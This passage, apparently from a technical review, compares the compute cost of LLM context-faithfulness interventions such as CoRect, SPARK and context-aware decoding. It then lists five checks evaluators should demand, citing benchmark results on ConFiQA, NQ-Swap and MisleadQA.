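Silencing a feed-forward layer completely can save time, since the model can skip its computation. SPARK's gates add only one dot product per layer. The second run in context-aware decoding can happen in parallel with the first.

CoRect requires more computation because, when answering questions, it applies the logit lens to ten layers in each of its two runs. It therefore multiplies by $W_U$ 20 times per token, two of which would happen anyway. In Llama-3-8B, $W_U$ contains about 525 million numbers, so the other 18 take about 9.5 billion multiplications of individual numbers, more than one ordinary run of the whole model. Hardware can process these together, so the delay could be much smaller than that total suggests. But CoRect can identify its target token only after both runs have finished, so changing earlier layers presumably requires a third run.

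Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CoRect adds a "non-negligible" overhead and suggest reusing the stored computation for the prompt, but they give no timings. Anyone considering it should measure the delay per token on their own hardware, with prompts of realistic length.

### Checks to demand

An evaluator should ask for at least five things before accepting that an intervention works:

1. **Controls with random layers and equally large changes.** Beating the unmodified model doesn't establish that the choice of layers matters. The control should change the same number of layers, with writes of similar length, and receive the same training.

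2. **A baseline that changes only the prompt.** On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, presenting the passage as someone's opinion raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's context recall from 26.2% to 66.2%, as Huang and colleagues report. ParamMute reached 81.2%, so a new prompt alone achieved almost three-quarters of its gain. The same prompt did little for multi-step questions, where context recall rose only from 14.9% to 16.8%.

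3. **Separate scores for questions with and without a conflict.** In Ma and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B, context-aware decoding raised accuracy on NQ-Swap and on average, but cut it on ordinary Natural Questions from 46.3% to 33.5%.

4. **Wrong documents as well as right ones.** Every passage in CoFaithfulQA contains the answer, so a model that believed anything it read could get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the rates of correct, misled and declined answers together. If the prompt contains several documents, the evaluator should also vary their order.

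5. **More than one model family.** CoRect improved all four models in its own paper but cost Qwen3-8B 14 points in the SPARK comparison. Families also differ before any intervention: in *MisleadQA*, true but inapplicable statements misled OLMo-2-13B in 72.8% of cases and the other five models in 16% to 26%.
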